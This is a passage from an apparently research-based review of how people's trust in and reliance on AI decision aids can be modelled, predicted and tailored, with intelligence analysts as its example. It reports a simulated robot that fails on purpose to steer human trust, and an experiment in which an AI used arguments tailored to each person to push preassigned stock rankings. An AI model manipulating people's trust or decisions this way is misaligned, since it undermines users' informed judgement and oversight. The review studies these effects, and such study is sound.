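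Checking the draft more carefully therefore does little to protect against errors from earlier phases. Suppose each phase independently introduces an error in one in ten analyses, and the analyst catches half of the errors in framing and analysis, none in filtering and nine in ten in drafting. About 80 per cent of her reports would be free of errors. Catching every drafting error would raise this only to 81 per cent, while catching half of the filtering errors would raise it to 85 per cent.

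The National Academies describes a partial safeguard in future systems, which would search all the available data for evidence for and against a leading hypothesis. If that search includes the rejected reports, it may find the newspaper notice, particularly if the analyst asks what she would expect to see if the exercise were real. If it covers only the reports that passed the filter, it will find nothing new. A search of everything could still fail if the system again rates the notice as irrelevant, so she might also ask a colleague to search or use a different tool.

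Finding the cause afterwards can be just as hard. One of Dorton's participants could not tell whether an AI system had missed something or a person had disregarded its alert. A miss would be a reason to trust the system less, while a disregarded alert would be a reason to look at how people were using it. An organisation can distinguish the two only if it records what the system rejected and what people discarded.

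## Models that predict a person's trust and reliance

The descriptive models discussed earlier suggest that an analyst's trust will fall when her tool gets eight of its first 20 entries wrong, and may recover once the tool improves. A predictive model forecasts a particular person's next rating or decision, so it has to give a specific value, such as a trust rating of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the twentieth entry. A researcher can then ask the analyst for her rating and compare it with the forecast.

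To fit such a model, researchers need an ordered record for each person of what the system did, whether it was right, and how the person responded. They fit the model to part of the data and test its predictions on the rest. They also need to compare those predictions with a baseline, such as an older model or the rule that people will do what they did last time. Even a model that beats its baseline for new people may predict poorly when the task or the system changes.

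### From reported trust to hidden trust

Lee and Moray built an early model for predicting trust in 1992. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe it as a time series that calculates an operator's trust from their trust a moment earlier, their performance on the task, and whether the automation has failed. Because the model is linear, the tenth failure lowers trust by as much as the first, and a long run of failures can push predicted trust below zero.

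In 2006 Gao and Lee modelled how trust affects an operator's decision to rely on automation. In their model, operators weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in their own manual control, and switch between automatic and manual control only when the difference passes a threshold. An operator may therefore keep using the automation after a small loss of trust but take over after a slightly larger one.

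People at work rarely stop to rate their trust, so later researchers treated it as a hidden state that a model infers from behaviour. Xu and Dudek's Optimo model (2015) estimates trust from a robot's performance and the person's actions, such as intervening.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. In their task, a robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and a person can let it continue or step in. The team scores nothing when the person steps in. When the person lets the robot take the glass, the team gains 3 points if the robot succeeds and loses 9 if it fails. With a bottle, the team gains 1 point if the robot succeeds and loses nothing if it fails.

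The value of letting the robot take the glass depends on *b*, the person's belief that it will succeed:

value = 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*)

This value is positive only when *b* is above 0.75. Chen and colleagues assume that people are more likely to choose the better option as its advantage grows, but don't always choose it. The probability that a person lets the robot continue is 1/(1 + e^(−value)), which is 86 per cent if *b* is 0.9 and 35 per cent if *b* is 0.7.

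The robot can also use these figures to infer trust from what the person does. If it initially considers high trust (*b* = 0.9) and low trust (*b* = 0.7) equally likely, the probability of high trust rises to 0.86/(0.86 + 0.35), or 71 per cent, when the person lets it take the glass, and falls to 18 per cent when the person steps in. With the same initial beliefs, letting the robot take a bottle would raise the probability only to 52 per cent, because the person loses nothing if the robot drops it. By the same reasoning, an analyst who accepts an AI's suggestion for a file name reveals little about whether she would accept its assessment of a coup.

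Chen and colleagues used data from 222 online participants to fit two models, one in which *b* depends on trust and one in which it stays constant. The model with trust fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40 (closer to zero is better). But it had two coefficients for each type of object, while the other model had one. A standard penalty of one point for each of the three extra coefficients would cancel almost all of the advantage. Both log-likelihoods were also calculated on the data used to fit the models. The result is therefore weak evidence that trust improves predictions.

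They then tested a robot that used the model to plan, with 201 new people online and 20 in person. It moved the bottles first, and its teams scored higher than those of a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass. The plan therefore worked for new people doing the same task, but a fixed rule to move the safest objects first might have worked as well. The test did not measure how accurately the model predicted each person's choices.

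Researchers have explained people's reliance on AI advice with different models. Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) used prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, built a Markov model instead of treating reliance as a cost-benefit analysis. In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the present one. They report that their model predicted reliance better than various baselines on experimental data, and they used it to study how stakes and previous experience affect trust.

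*Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) describes a model that first estimates how a person would decide alone and then how the AI's advice changes the weight they give to each piece of information. If the person answers before seeing the advice, that answer improves the estimate. If the person trusts the AI, its agreement can strengthen their first answer and its disagreement can make them reconsider it. The paper contrasts this approach with "black-box" models, which are easy to apply to many forms of AI assistance but don't show why a person followed the advice.

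### The Beta model, worked through

Guo and Yang's own model treats trust as a running tally of good and bad experiences. After each task, trust follows a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape (this *b* has nothing to do with the belief in Chen and colleagues' model). The forecast is the distribution's mean:

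trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each time the system succeeds, *a* rises by a weight *w*ₛ, and each time it fails, *b* rises by a weight *w*_f. Each person has their own values for four numbers: the starting values of *a* and *b*, and the two weights.

Suppose the analyst starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, and gives a success a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 3.

| Event | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
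| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Success | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Success | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Failure | 8 | 7 | 0.53 |

A colleague who starts at the same point but gives both outcomes a weight of 1 ends with *a* = 8 and *b* = 5, so his trust rises to 0.62, whereas hers fell after the same three events.

Guo and Yang chose this form to match three earlier findings: present trust depends on past trust, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust settles with experience. Failures can matter more even when the weights are equal. From 0.60, the colleague's first success would add about 4 points out of 100, while a failure would subtract about 5. Trust settles because each event becomes a smaller part of the tally. A failure at the start would lower the analyst's trust from 0.60 to 0.46, but only to 0.58 if *a* were 60 and *b* were 40.

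If the system succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust approaches

*r* *w*ₛ / (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f)

For a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, the colleague's trust approaches 0.80 and the analyst's approaches 0.57, so more experience won't close the gap between them.

The model also predicts the analyst's trust in the tool that improved. With her starting values and weights, her trust is 0.39 after 12 right entries and eight wrong ones. It rises to 0.77 after 100 more entries, 98 of them right. If the tool had been that accurate from the beginning, her trust would have reached 0.91 after 100 entries. These figures assume that she learns whether each entry is right.

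These figures may exaggerate how long the early errors matter. Guo and Yang assume that the system's ability stays constant, so the tally gives an error from before the repair the same weight as one from yesterday. An analyst who knew about the repair might sensibly restart the tally. In the model, the order of events affects her trust along the way but not its final level, and a failure can only lower it. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) cites conflicting research in which people trusted a system even more after it had recovered from small, brief lapses.

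What colleagues say can also change a person's trust, as it did in several of Dorton's incidents. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams. In its model, a person who hears how much a teammate trusts a robot compares that with their own earlier trust and updates the tally. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully and as a single number.

### How accurate the forecasts are

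Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while the drones searched images for threats. The drones detected threats with 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliability, and each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To forecast one person's ratings, the researchers fitted the model's four parameters for each of the other 38 people and used the results as a starting estimate. They then adjusted the estimate using the person's own ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that.

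The Beta model's root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones, averaged 0.072, or about seven points on a scale of 100. Lee and Moray's model had an error of 0.101 and Optimo 0.139. Guo and Yang had removed the behavioural inputs from both of those models so that all three used only the drones' performance history. The Beta model was the most accurate with that history alone, but the full version of Optimo, which also uses people's interventions, might have done better.

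Two later studies used the same model.

| Study | People | Ratings used from the person | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | 39 | First 10, then every tenth | 0.072 |
| Bhat and colleagues | 45 | First 20, then every fifth | 0.127 |
| Chung and Yang | 130 | All earlier ratings | 0.078 |

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, had people play a soldier who searches 100 houses. At each house, a drone recommends either sending in an armoured robot, which takes about ten seconds, or entering directly, which is faster but reduces the soldier's health if there is a threat inside. The model's error in predicting trust was larger than in the first study, even though the model had more of each person's ratings. Bhat and colleagues didn't compare the model with any other, so we can't tell whether the error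 was larger because trust was harder to predict in this task.

One reason may be that they counted a recommendation as successful only if following it earned more at that house than doing the opposite. A recommendation to send the robot into a house that turned out to be empty therefore counted as a failure, even if the precaution was sensible. An analyst makes the same kind of judgement when they mark down a warning system each time a feared coup doesn't happen.

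Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, used a drone task again, with a detector that was only 62 to 70 per cent reliable. The model's error was close to that in the first study, so its form seems to work for somewhat less reliable systems too. But in each study, researchers fitted the four numbers again with data from the new task. None of them used the numbers fitted for a person on one system to forecast that person's trust in another, which an organisation would want to do when it replaces a tool.

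These experiments also suited the model unusually well because participants could see after each trial whether the system had been right. Analysts seldom get such feedback, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who got none followed good and bad advisers equally often.

The comparisons lack a simple baseline, such as a rule that repeats a person's last rating. Most participants' trust settled down, so this rule might have been hard to beat. The average values Chung and Yang report for their largest group suggest this. With a starting *a* of 232, a starting *b* of 128 and weights of about 2, one failure lowers predicted trust by only a third of a point out of 100. A few people with very large values may have raised these averages, but for a person with these values, the forecast is almost flat.

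Guo and Yang's results partly show how much a personal model adds to one fitted to everybody. Their model starts with estimates from other people and relies more on the person's own ratings as they accumulate. Extending the initial period of ratings from five trials to 40 reduced the error only from 0.076 to 0.068. Collecting later ratings every second trial instead of every 25th reduced it more, from 0.085 to 0.059, but few analysts would agree to rate a tool after every other report. Guo and Yang did not test a version with no personal ratings, so the full gain from personalising the model is unknown.

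### Types of trust curve

A model for each type of user could be a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. Guo and Yang used a clustering method to group people with similar scores and found three types. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" changes with the system's performance and settles, roughly as the model predicts. "Disbelievers" have constantly low trust, and the trust of "oscillators" swings widely. Bhat and colleagues and Chung and Yang found the same three types. The table shows Chung and Yang's results, with typical trust calculated from the average logarithms they report.

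| Type | People | Typical trust | Model's error | Followed detector without checking | Total score (of 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.57 | 0.057 | 42% | 1,082 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.12 | 0.064 | 18% | 963 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.38 | 0.243 | 40% | 1,087 |

The repetition is encouraging, but all three studies come from overlapping research teams and group people by the same two measures, average trust and the model's error. An oscillator is therefore partly defined as someone whose trust the model predicts badly. The method would also produce groups if people varied smoothly from one extreme to the other. Two other teams used different measures, and each found two types. McMahon and colleagues called theirs followers and preservers, and Liu and colleagues called theirs confident and sceptical.

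People with different patterns of trust do not necessarily differ in how they rely on a system. The oscillators' trust ratings swung widely, yet they followed the detector without checking about as often as the Bayesian decision makers did and scored about the same. The disbelievers did behave differently, checking the images in 78 per cent of trials. This did not reliably improve their detection scores, and the time it took lowered their steering scores. These results give designers who want to change how people use the detector a reason to treat disbelievers separately, but little reason to do so for oscillators.

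An organisation would also need to know a new user's type before collecting 100 ratings. Chung and Yang tried to predict it from a questionnaire covering 28 characteristics. Seven differed between the types. For example, disbelievers had the highest neuroticism and the lowest expectation that automation will be nearly perfect. With 28 tests, about one or two differences would probably appear by chance. Two of the seven, extraversion and the expectation of near-perfect automation, had also differed between the types in Bhat and colleagues' study, so they are more credible than the rest.

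Chung and Yang then built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits, from the seven characteristics. It assigned 70 per cent of a held-out test group to the right type. However, 91 of the 130 participants were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that type for everyone would also be right about 70 per cent of the time. Unlike that guess, the tree identified some disbelievers and oscillators, but it misclassified some Bayesian decision makers. The test was also slightly too easy, because the researchers had used all 130 people, including the test group, to choose the seven characteristics.

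### A prototype for intelligence analysis

Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues (2023), in *Wires Crossed in A Digital World*, applied a predictive model to a task much closer to an analyst's. They built a web tool that recommends news articles, eight at a time, in answer to an intelligence question. The user can accept, reject or ignore each article. The researchers wanted to detect falling trust from users' behaviour, without interrupting them to ask.

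The researchers first had six volunteers, acting as analysts, use a competent version of the tool that recommended relevant articles and an incompetent version that mostly did not. Trust ratings rose and fell with the tool's competence, and fell further than they rose. Decisions took 17 to 19 seconds on average with both versions, although the researchers had expected people to reject articles faster with the incompetent one. Users who trusted the tool sometimes accepted an article on its title alone, while users who had given up on it rejected articles without opening them, so a model that recorded only whether people opened articles would confuse the two groups.

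The next version included an instance-based learning model from Carnegie Mellon University that forecasts a person's choice from the outcomes of similar past cases. For each article, the model estimates how likely the user is to accept, reject or ignore it (for example, 50, 20 and 30 per cent). When her action doesn't match the forecast, the tool prompts her for the reasons, such as the article's date, source or relevance, and the model uses her answer to adjust later forecasts. The tool can also show her which keywords led to the recommendation and suggest new ones.

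This model forecasts the analyst's actions rather than her trust, so a wrong forecast doesn't always mean that her trust has fallen. She might reject an article because she read the same story an hour ago. Prompting her is still reasonable because her answer can reveal the cause, but repeated prompts could irritate her. Chaparro Osman and colleagues were still collecting data in the final test when they published, and they give neither an error rate for the forecasts nor a baseline. The prototype shows that engineers can connect such a model to an analyst's tool, but it doesn't yet show that the model predicts her choices well or improves her trust.

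### Users of language models, and simulated users

Most current AI tools for analysts produce text, which is harder to fit into these models. The Beta model needs each output to be a success or a failure, but a draft may contain 20 correct sentences, one wrong date and an omission that nobody has noticed. Guo and Yang suggest extending the model to several levels of performance and to results that arrive late. Someone would still have to decide whether the draft as a whole was a success, and the forecast would depend on that decision. How a language model presents an answer also matters, and a count of past successes and failures doesn't capture this. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a conversation persuaded many more people than a one-line statement of the same wrong answer.

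Developers might also want to test a tool on simulated users before giving it to analysts. Chaparro Osman and colleagues cite related work by Reinert and colleagues (2023), who used cognitive models to create "digital twins" of different types of user. Developers could instead prompt a language model to play the analyst. Like any other predictive model, either kind of simulation should be tested against the decisions of people whose data was not used to build it. Matching the average acceptance rate would not be enough, because a simulation could accept the same share of outputs as real analysts but accept different ones. If it also caught different errors from the ones people catch, it could make a tool look safer or more dangerous than it is.

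### Why an accurate forecast can describe misplaced reliance

A forecast of trust or reliance describes only the user. To find out whether either is appropriate, someone also has to measure the system.

A model can perfectly predict when a person will rely on an AI, even if that person accepts wrong verdicts as often as right ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 verdicts, 60 of them right, and an analyst accepts those worded assertively and rejects the rest. If 42 of the right verdicts and 28 of the wrong ones are worded assertively, she accepts 70 per cent of each and so isn't discriminating between them. A model that has learned her habit still predicts all 100 of her decisions, because her behaviour is regular.

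Similarly, a model can predict a person's trust accurately even when that trust is poorly calibrated. The analyst whose trust approaches 0.57 in a system that is right 80 per cent of the time will be highly predictable after a few hundred trials, but if her ratings mean what they appear to mean, she will also permanently undertrust the system. The term "Bayesian decision maker" describes only how a person's trust changes, so it can apply to someone whose trust settles at the wrong level.

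A single number for trust may be the wrong thing to predict. Chung and Yang's least reliable detector was right in 62 of 100 trials, only ten of which contained threats. Eight of its 44 alarms and 54 of its 56 "clear" signals were right, so a sensible user would check the alarms and accept most of the clear signals. The Beta model counts a missed threat and a false alarm as the same kind of failure, and it would give the same forecast for this user as for one who accepted the alarms and checked the clear signals, provided their ratings were the same.

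Designing a robot to maximise trust can make results worse. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would drop the wine glass nine times in ten. The team's average score was −1.65 when the robot planned to maximise the person's trust, and −1.36 when it planned to maximise the score. In the second case, it sometimes dropped bottles on purpose so that people would trust it less and step in before it reached for the glass. These scores come from the fitted model, not from real people.

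The intelligence prototype has a less obvious version of the same problem. A tool that learns which articles an analyst accepts can get better at recommending ones she will accept. If she thinks a mutiny over pay is unlikely and rejects articles about soldiers' wages, the tool may stop showing them to her. Both its forecasts and her trust could improve as a result. Chaparro Osman and colleagues recognise that "the user may not always be right" and hope to add a model of an ideal analyst, so that the tool can prompt people whose search is too narrow.

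Forecasts of reliance are more useful when an organisation combines them with tests of the system. Suppose a model predicts a 90 per cent chance that the analyst will accept a verdict, and such verdicts are wrong 40 per cent of the time in tests. If she can't tell the wrong verdicts from the right ones, the chance that she will accept an error is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent. If she is 99 per cent likely to accept a date, and such dates are wrong 2 per cent of the time, the chance is about 2 per cent. A warning would therefore do more good on the verdicts, even though she relies on the dates more.

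## Trials of tailoring AI to groups and individuals

An organisation that can predict which errors an analyst will accept can try to change what she sees. It could change the algorithm, for example by loosening the filter for analysts who are quick to discard irrelevant reports. A looser filter misses fewer relevant reports but passes on more irrelevant ones. The organisation could instead change the presentation, by showing some people explanations and others only the answers, or the timing, by withholding the AI's verdict until the analyst has recorded her own.

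Each change can apply to all users, to a group such as new recruits, to one person, or to a single case regardless of who is working on it. Either the system or the user can make the choice. For example, an analyst might turn off explanations in a menu, or the tool might hide them because she makes more mistakes with them. Trials of tailoring are easy to misread without these distinctions, since a system that seems to adapt to people may succeed because it adapts to cases.

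### When separate designs are worth having

Suppose a tool comes in two designs, and 60 per cent of its users are novices. The table shows how often users reach the right answer.

| | Novices (60%) | Experts (40%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets design A | 78% | 82% | 79.6% |
| Everyone gets design B | 74% | 84% | 78.0% |
| Novices get A, experts get B | 78% | 84% | 80.4% |

This is a crossover interaction. If B gave experts 81 per cent instead of 84, A would be best for both groups, so nobody would gain from tailoring.

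Perfect tailoring raises accuracy from 79.6 to 80.4 per cent, or eight more correct answers in every 1,000. Improving design A by one percentage point for everybody would raise accuracy more.

The organisation also has to sort people correctly. If it gives the right design to a share *q* of each group, average accuracy is

0.6 × (78*q* + 74(1 − *q*)) + 0.4 × (84*q* + 82(1 − *q*)) = 77.2 + 3.2*q*

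Sorting 80 per cent of people correctly gives an accuracy of about 79.8 per cent, less than 0.2 points above giving everyone A. Sorting 75 per cent correctly gives 79.6 per cent, which is no improvement over giving everyone A. Chung and Yang's decision tree, which sorted people by their pattern of trust, was right 70 per cent of the time. Sorting at that rate would lower accuracy here to 79.4 per cent.

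The organisation should give B only to people who are more than two-thirds likely to be experts, because a novice who wrongly gets B loses four points, while an expert who rightly gets it gains only two. The average also obscures the novices' losses. If 80 per cent of 1,000 users are sorted correctly, 320 experts gain two points each and 120 novices lose four each.

Showing that the crossover exists would also take a large experiment. If scores varied as much as in the earlier example, researchers would need about 1,760 experts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the experts' two-point gain.

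### Letting users set the level of explanation

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, tested whether people do better when they choose how much explanation they get. Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who read passages and counted the errors in each with help from a simulated AI. A plain format gave only the AI's count. A fuller format gave the counts from six models, with statistics on how well each model fitted, and left the analyst to pick one. Hood let half of the participants choose their format and gave the other half no choice.

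Of the people who could choose a format, 68 per cent took the plain one. Among people without a choice, those given the fuller format made fewer mistakes. People with a choice did about as well as those given the fuller format, whichever format they picked.

Hood concludes that professionals are more accurate when they have a choice, but choice had no reliable effect on accuracy overall. His results support the narrower claim that choice removed the disadvantage of the plain format. An organisation could have reached the same accuracy by giving everyone the fuller format.

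Choice had a much larger effect on whether people finished the task. About 89 per cent of those with a choice did so, compared with 45 per cent of those without. That is an advantage for a tool that people are free to abandon, but the difference in completion makes the accuracy results harder to interpret, because the 28 people who finished without a choice may have differed from the 34 who gave up. The monograph also gives the same pair of averages, 3.90 and 3.30, for the number of mistakes and for people's ratings of their own reliance, so at least one pair is probably wrong.

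The experiment can't show whether choice improved calibration. Hood drew the AI's counts at random from a range centred on the right answer, so the fuller format couldn't help people tell which counts were close.

His participants were also required to choose, rather than having to find a setting in a menu. According to *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023), an article about recommendation systems for intelligence analysts, few users of real recommendation systems adjust the controls. Those who do may choose what they like, and the experiment with photographs of meals suggests that what people like is a poor guide to what helps them.

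### Choosing when to advise

A system can also stay silent when its advice would probably do harm. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online participants. Each participant estimated how likely 50 real defendants in the United States were to commit another crime or miss a court date if released before trial.

Noti and Chen trained a policy on 6,250 predictions by 250 people to show an algorithm's estimate when it was likely to be more accurate than the person's own. A different group of participants then gave their own estimates, and the policy decided whether to show them the algorithm's, which they could use to revise their answers. The policy based each decision on the facts of the case, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first answer. It kept no profile of the person, so it adapted to each case rather than to the individual.

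The score in the table is 1 minus the square of the error. If someone puts the chance of a violation at 40 per cent and the defendant goes on to violate the terms of release, the error is 0.6 and the score is 0.64. A false alarm is an estimate above 30 per cent for a defendant who kept to the terms, and a miss is a lower estimate for one who violated them.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | False alarms | Misses |
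|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the trained policy selected it | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

Choosing when to show the estimate raised the score by 0.011 over always showing it. Always showing it raised the score by 0.051 over never showing it, so better timing added about a fifth as much as the advice itself. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, slightly higher than people with the trained policy.

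The advantage over constant advice was larger on a simpler score, 1 minus the error (0.622 against 0.578), but that score rewards exaggeration. If a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of violating the terms, the expected error is 0.42 for an honest answer of 30 per cent and only 0.30 for an answer of zero. Participants who always saw the algorithm's estimates had almost stopped answering zero, because the algorithm never estimated zero, and this may explain part of the larger gap.

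The policy also produced about 102 fewer false alarms per 1,000 defendants than constant advice, but 31 more misses. About 326 of every 1,000 defendants in the experiment violated the terms. An analyst watching for a coup might reject that trade-off. In that case, her organisation would have to train a policy that counts a miss as worse than a false alarm.

People gave advice more weight when they saw it only occasionally, whether or not the advice deserved it. When their first estimate differed from the algorithm's, they adopted the algorithm's figure exactly in 74 per cent of the cases the policy selected and 68 per cent of those selected at random, but in only 31 per cent when they saw advice in every case. They therefore depended heavily on the policy to separate good advice from bad. If the policy began to select badly, perhaps because the cases had changed, people might follow the bad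 advice almost as readily.

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes TeamRules, a system that tailors both its algorithm and the timing of its advice to one person. It uses her past decisions to learn a set of rules for giving advice, and a separate model estimates the chance that she will accept it. The system advises her only if a rule covers the case and that chance is at least 50 per cent.

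This spares her advice that she would reject anyway, but it could also leave her alone with the mistakes she is surest of.

### Learning what each person needs

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a user and learns which form of support helps her. For each new question, the more successful of its two versions finds the most similar questions she has already answered and calculates her error rate with each form of support. It usually picks the form with the lowest error rate, but sometimes tries one it has less data on. After she answers, it records whether she was right and updates its estimates.

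Bhatt and colleagues first tested Modiste on simulated users modelled on data from 20 people. Some of these users did best when the form of support varied by question. For them, Modiste's error rate on an image task ended up 8 percentage points above that of the best possible policy, compared with 15 points for a policy learned from other people and 27 for the best fixed form of support. Modiste brought no improvement for users whose accuracy was the same with every form of support.

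They then recruited 80 people for two tasks. In the first, 30 people identified animals in 100 images, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with the distribution of answers from several human annotators. The better version of Modiste led to fewer errors than any other arrangement, including the policy learned from other people.

However, the researchers had corrupted the images so that the best support depended on the animal. People needed no help with birds, but did well with the model on deer and cats and with the annotators on horses and frogs. Since the corruption was the same for everyone, choosing support by animal alone might have worked as well as a personal policy. Each arrangement also had only five people, and the comparison used each person's last ten answers, for a total of 50 per arrangement.

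The second task was closer to ordinary knowledge work. Fifty people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, alone or with answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model since replaced. People with Modiste did better than those working alone, but on average no better than those who always saw the model's answers. Most participants were better off always seeing those answers, so a personal policy could improve little. Modiste did learn to withhold the model's answers from some people on mathematics questions, where the model was weak, and its results varied less from person to person.

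*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reported clearer gains. Participants had to choose which of two exercise plans was better for a fictional person. For each question, the system either gave no help or offered an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation on request.

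The researchers used records from 142 people to learn which kind of help to give in each of 64 situations. They defined the situations by the person's need for cognition, their knowledge, the topic, and whether the AI's recommendation was right. The system learned to maximise a reward

r = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*

where *p* is 1 if the person's present answer is right and *d* is 1 if they later answer a test question correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 gives a policy for immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 gives a policy for learning.

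In an experiment with 316 new people, the accuracy policy beat a system that always showed a recommendation and explanation, for people with a low need for cognition and for those with a high need. Those with a high need got 75 per cent of answers right under the policy, compared with 59 per cent for people alone and 71 per cent for the AI. In a second experiment, with 964 people, the accuracy policy also beat constant recommendations, constant explanations and randomly chosen help.

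These gains depended on information that no real system has, namely whether each recommendation was right. The policy tended to give no help when the recommendation was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that access to this information is unrealistic. Each question had only two options, so a system with this information could have answered every question correctly.

The gains also do not show that tailoring to personality helped. The accuracy policies for people with a high and a low need for cognition did not differ reliably in the help they provided, so most of the benefit probably came from adapting to the case. Nobody received the policy designed for the other group, so there was no test of whether the match mattered.

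The policies for learning differed between the groups. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but not reliably more than with constant recommendations and explanations. That advantage over the accuracy policy did not recur in the second experiment.

The researchers also found that people with a low need for cognition rarely asked for help when it was available only on request. If a tool lets users decide when to consult the AI, some may therefore work without its help.

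Tailoring AI to a person's behaviour might work better than tailoring it to their personality. Swaroop and colleagues, who found evidence that overreliance is a stable habit, report in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) that personality questionnaires hardly predicted it. They suggest that a system should adapt as it observes how a person uses its help. They also found signs that people who overrely on AI use some kinds of assistance differently from others. These signs are a reason to try adapting to overreliance, but they don't yet show that adapting improves decisions.

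### Tailoring the argument to the reader

Language models make it easy to tailor the presentation, because one model can write a different argument for each reader. In June 2026, for example, ChatGPT gained a personal finance feature that lets users save "financial memories" to personalise its answers. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 240 people to test how such tailoring affects decisions.

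Participants ranked three drug-company stocks with similar prospects, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's first ranking. It matched its manner to the personality of half the participants. It also framed its arguments around the circumstances and values of half the participants, chosen independently of the first half. Neither kind of tailoring changed the recommendation or the evidence.

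Arguments tailored to a person's circumstances and values raised the share of people who reconsidered from 35 to 59 per cent, and roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's manner to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their decisions. Neither kind of tailoring reliably changed how correct, intelligent or trustworthy people found the AI, although those who got tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced.

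Every ranking was defensible, so the experiment can't show that people's decisions became worse. But the AI's advice was no better supported for the people who got tailored arguments. Their reliance on the system rose while its trustworthiness and their trust in it stayed the same. An organisation that judged a tailored tool by its users' ratings would have missed the increase in reliance.

Exploratory analyses suggest that people with less investment expertise were easier to persuade. If this also holds for intelligence work, tailored arguments could have the most influence on the analysts least able to check them.

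Tailored arguments do not always persuade better. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which political messages that AI wrote for a reader's demographic and political profile were no more persuasive than general ones. They also cite larger studies in which the model's training and prompting mattered more than personalisation. The stock experiment may have found an effect because a person's circumstances bear directly on how much financial risk to take, and much less on whether a garrison has moved.

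### What individual tailoring costs

Learning which design suits one person takes many decisions with known answers. Suppose the organisation with designs A and B gives each person A for 30 decisions and B for 30, then keeps whichever produced more right answers for that person. A difference of two or four points is small compared with the chance variation over 30 decisions, so this method would pick the right design for only about 64 per cent of novices and 58 per cent of experts.

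Average accuracy would then be 79.2 per cent, lower than if everyone had kept design A. The organisation would need about 270 scored decisions from each person to match the accuracy of keeping everyone on A, not counting the right answers it lost while trying both designs. A more cautious system could start everyone on A and switch people to B only on strong evidence. That would do less harm, but few experts would ever get B.

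Modiste could learn from 100 decisions per person in the image task because the researchers made the differences between forms of support very large. Its participants also found out immediately whether each answer was right, which analysts seldom do.

What a system learns about a person may soon be out of date, because a record of how well an analyst works with one language model may poorly predict how well she will work with its replacement. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of misplaced reliance caused by trust, used both a well-calibrated AI that was right 71 per cent of the time and an overconfident one that was right 64 per cent of the time. Trials of tailoring need to compare AI systems in this way, because a policy that works with one may fail with another.

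Users change too. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people's first estimates improved relative to the algorithm's, so the policy advised them less often. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) argue that people and machines should adapt to each other continuously. Such adaptation could keep a policy current, but would also make it hard to tell whether a change in an analyst's reliance came from her or from the system.

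Changing how a tool presents its advice can itself alter reliance. In two of Hood's other experiments, online participants judged film posters with advice from an AI. For some, the advice switched from words to percentages, or the reverse, between practice and the task. Among people whom the experiment had led to feel inexpert, those who saw the switch accepted more recommendations than those who didn't. A tool that keeps adjusting its presentation might therefore increase reliance among the people it is meant to make more careful.

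Adaptive systems are also harder to test. The policy that Buçinca and colleagues learned distinguished 64 situations, so testing each with 100 decisions would take 6,400 decisions. Modiste's policy can change after every answer, so the version an analyst uses may differ from the one testers approved a week earlier. If she makes a serious mistake, investigators will need a record of what the tool showed her and why.

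A system that adapts to each person's overreliance needs a history of that person's errors, which raises privacy problems. Analysts who expect managers to read that history may follow the AI whenever disagreement looks risky, which would distort both the data and their judgement. In intelligence work, an adversary who stole these histories could learn which arguments persuade each analyst.

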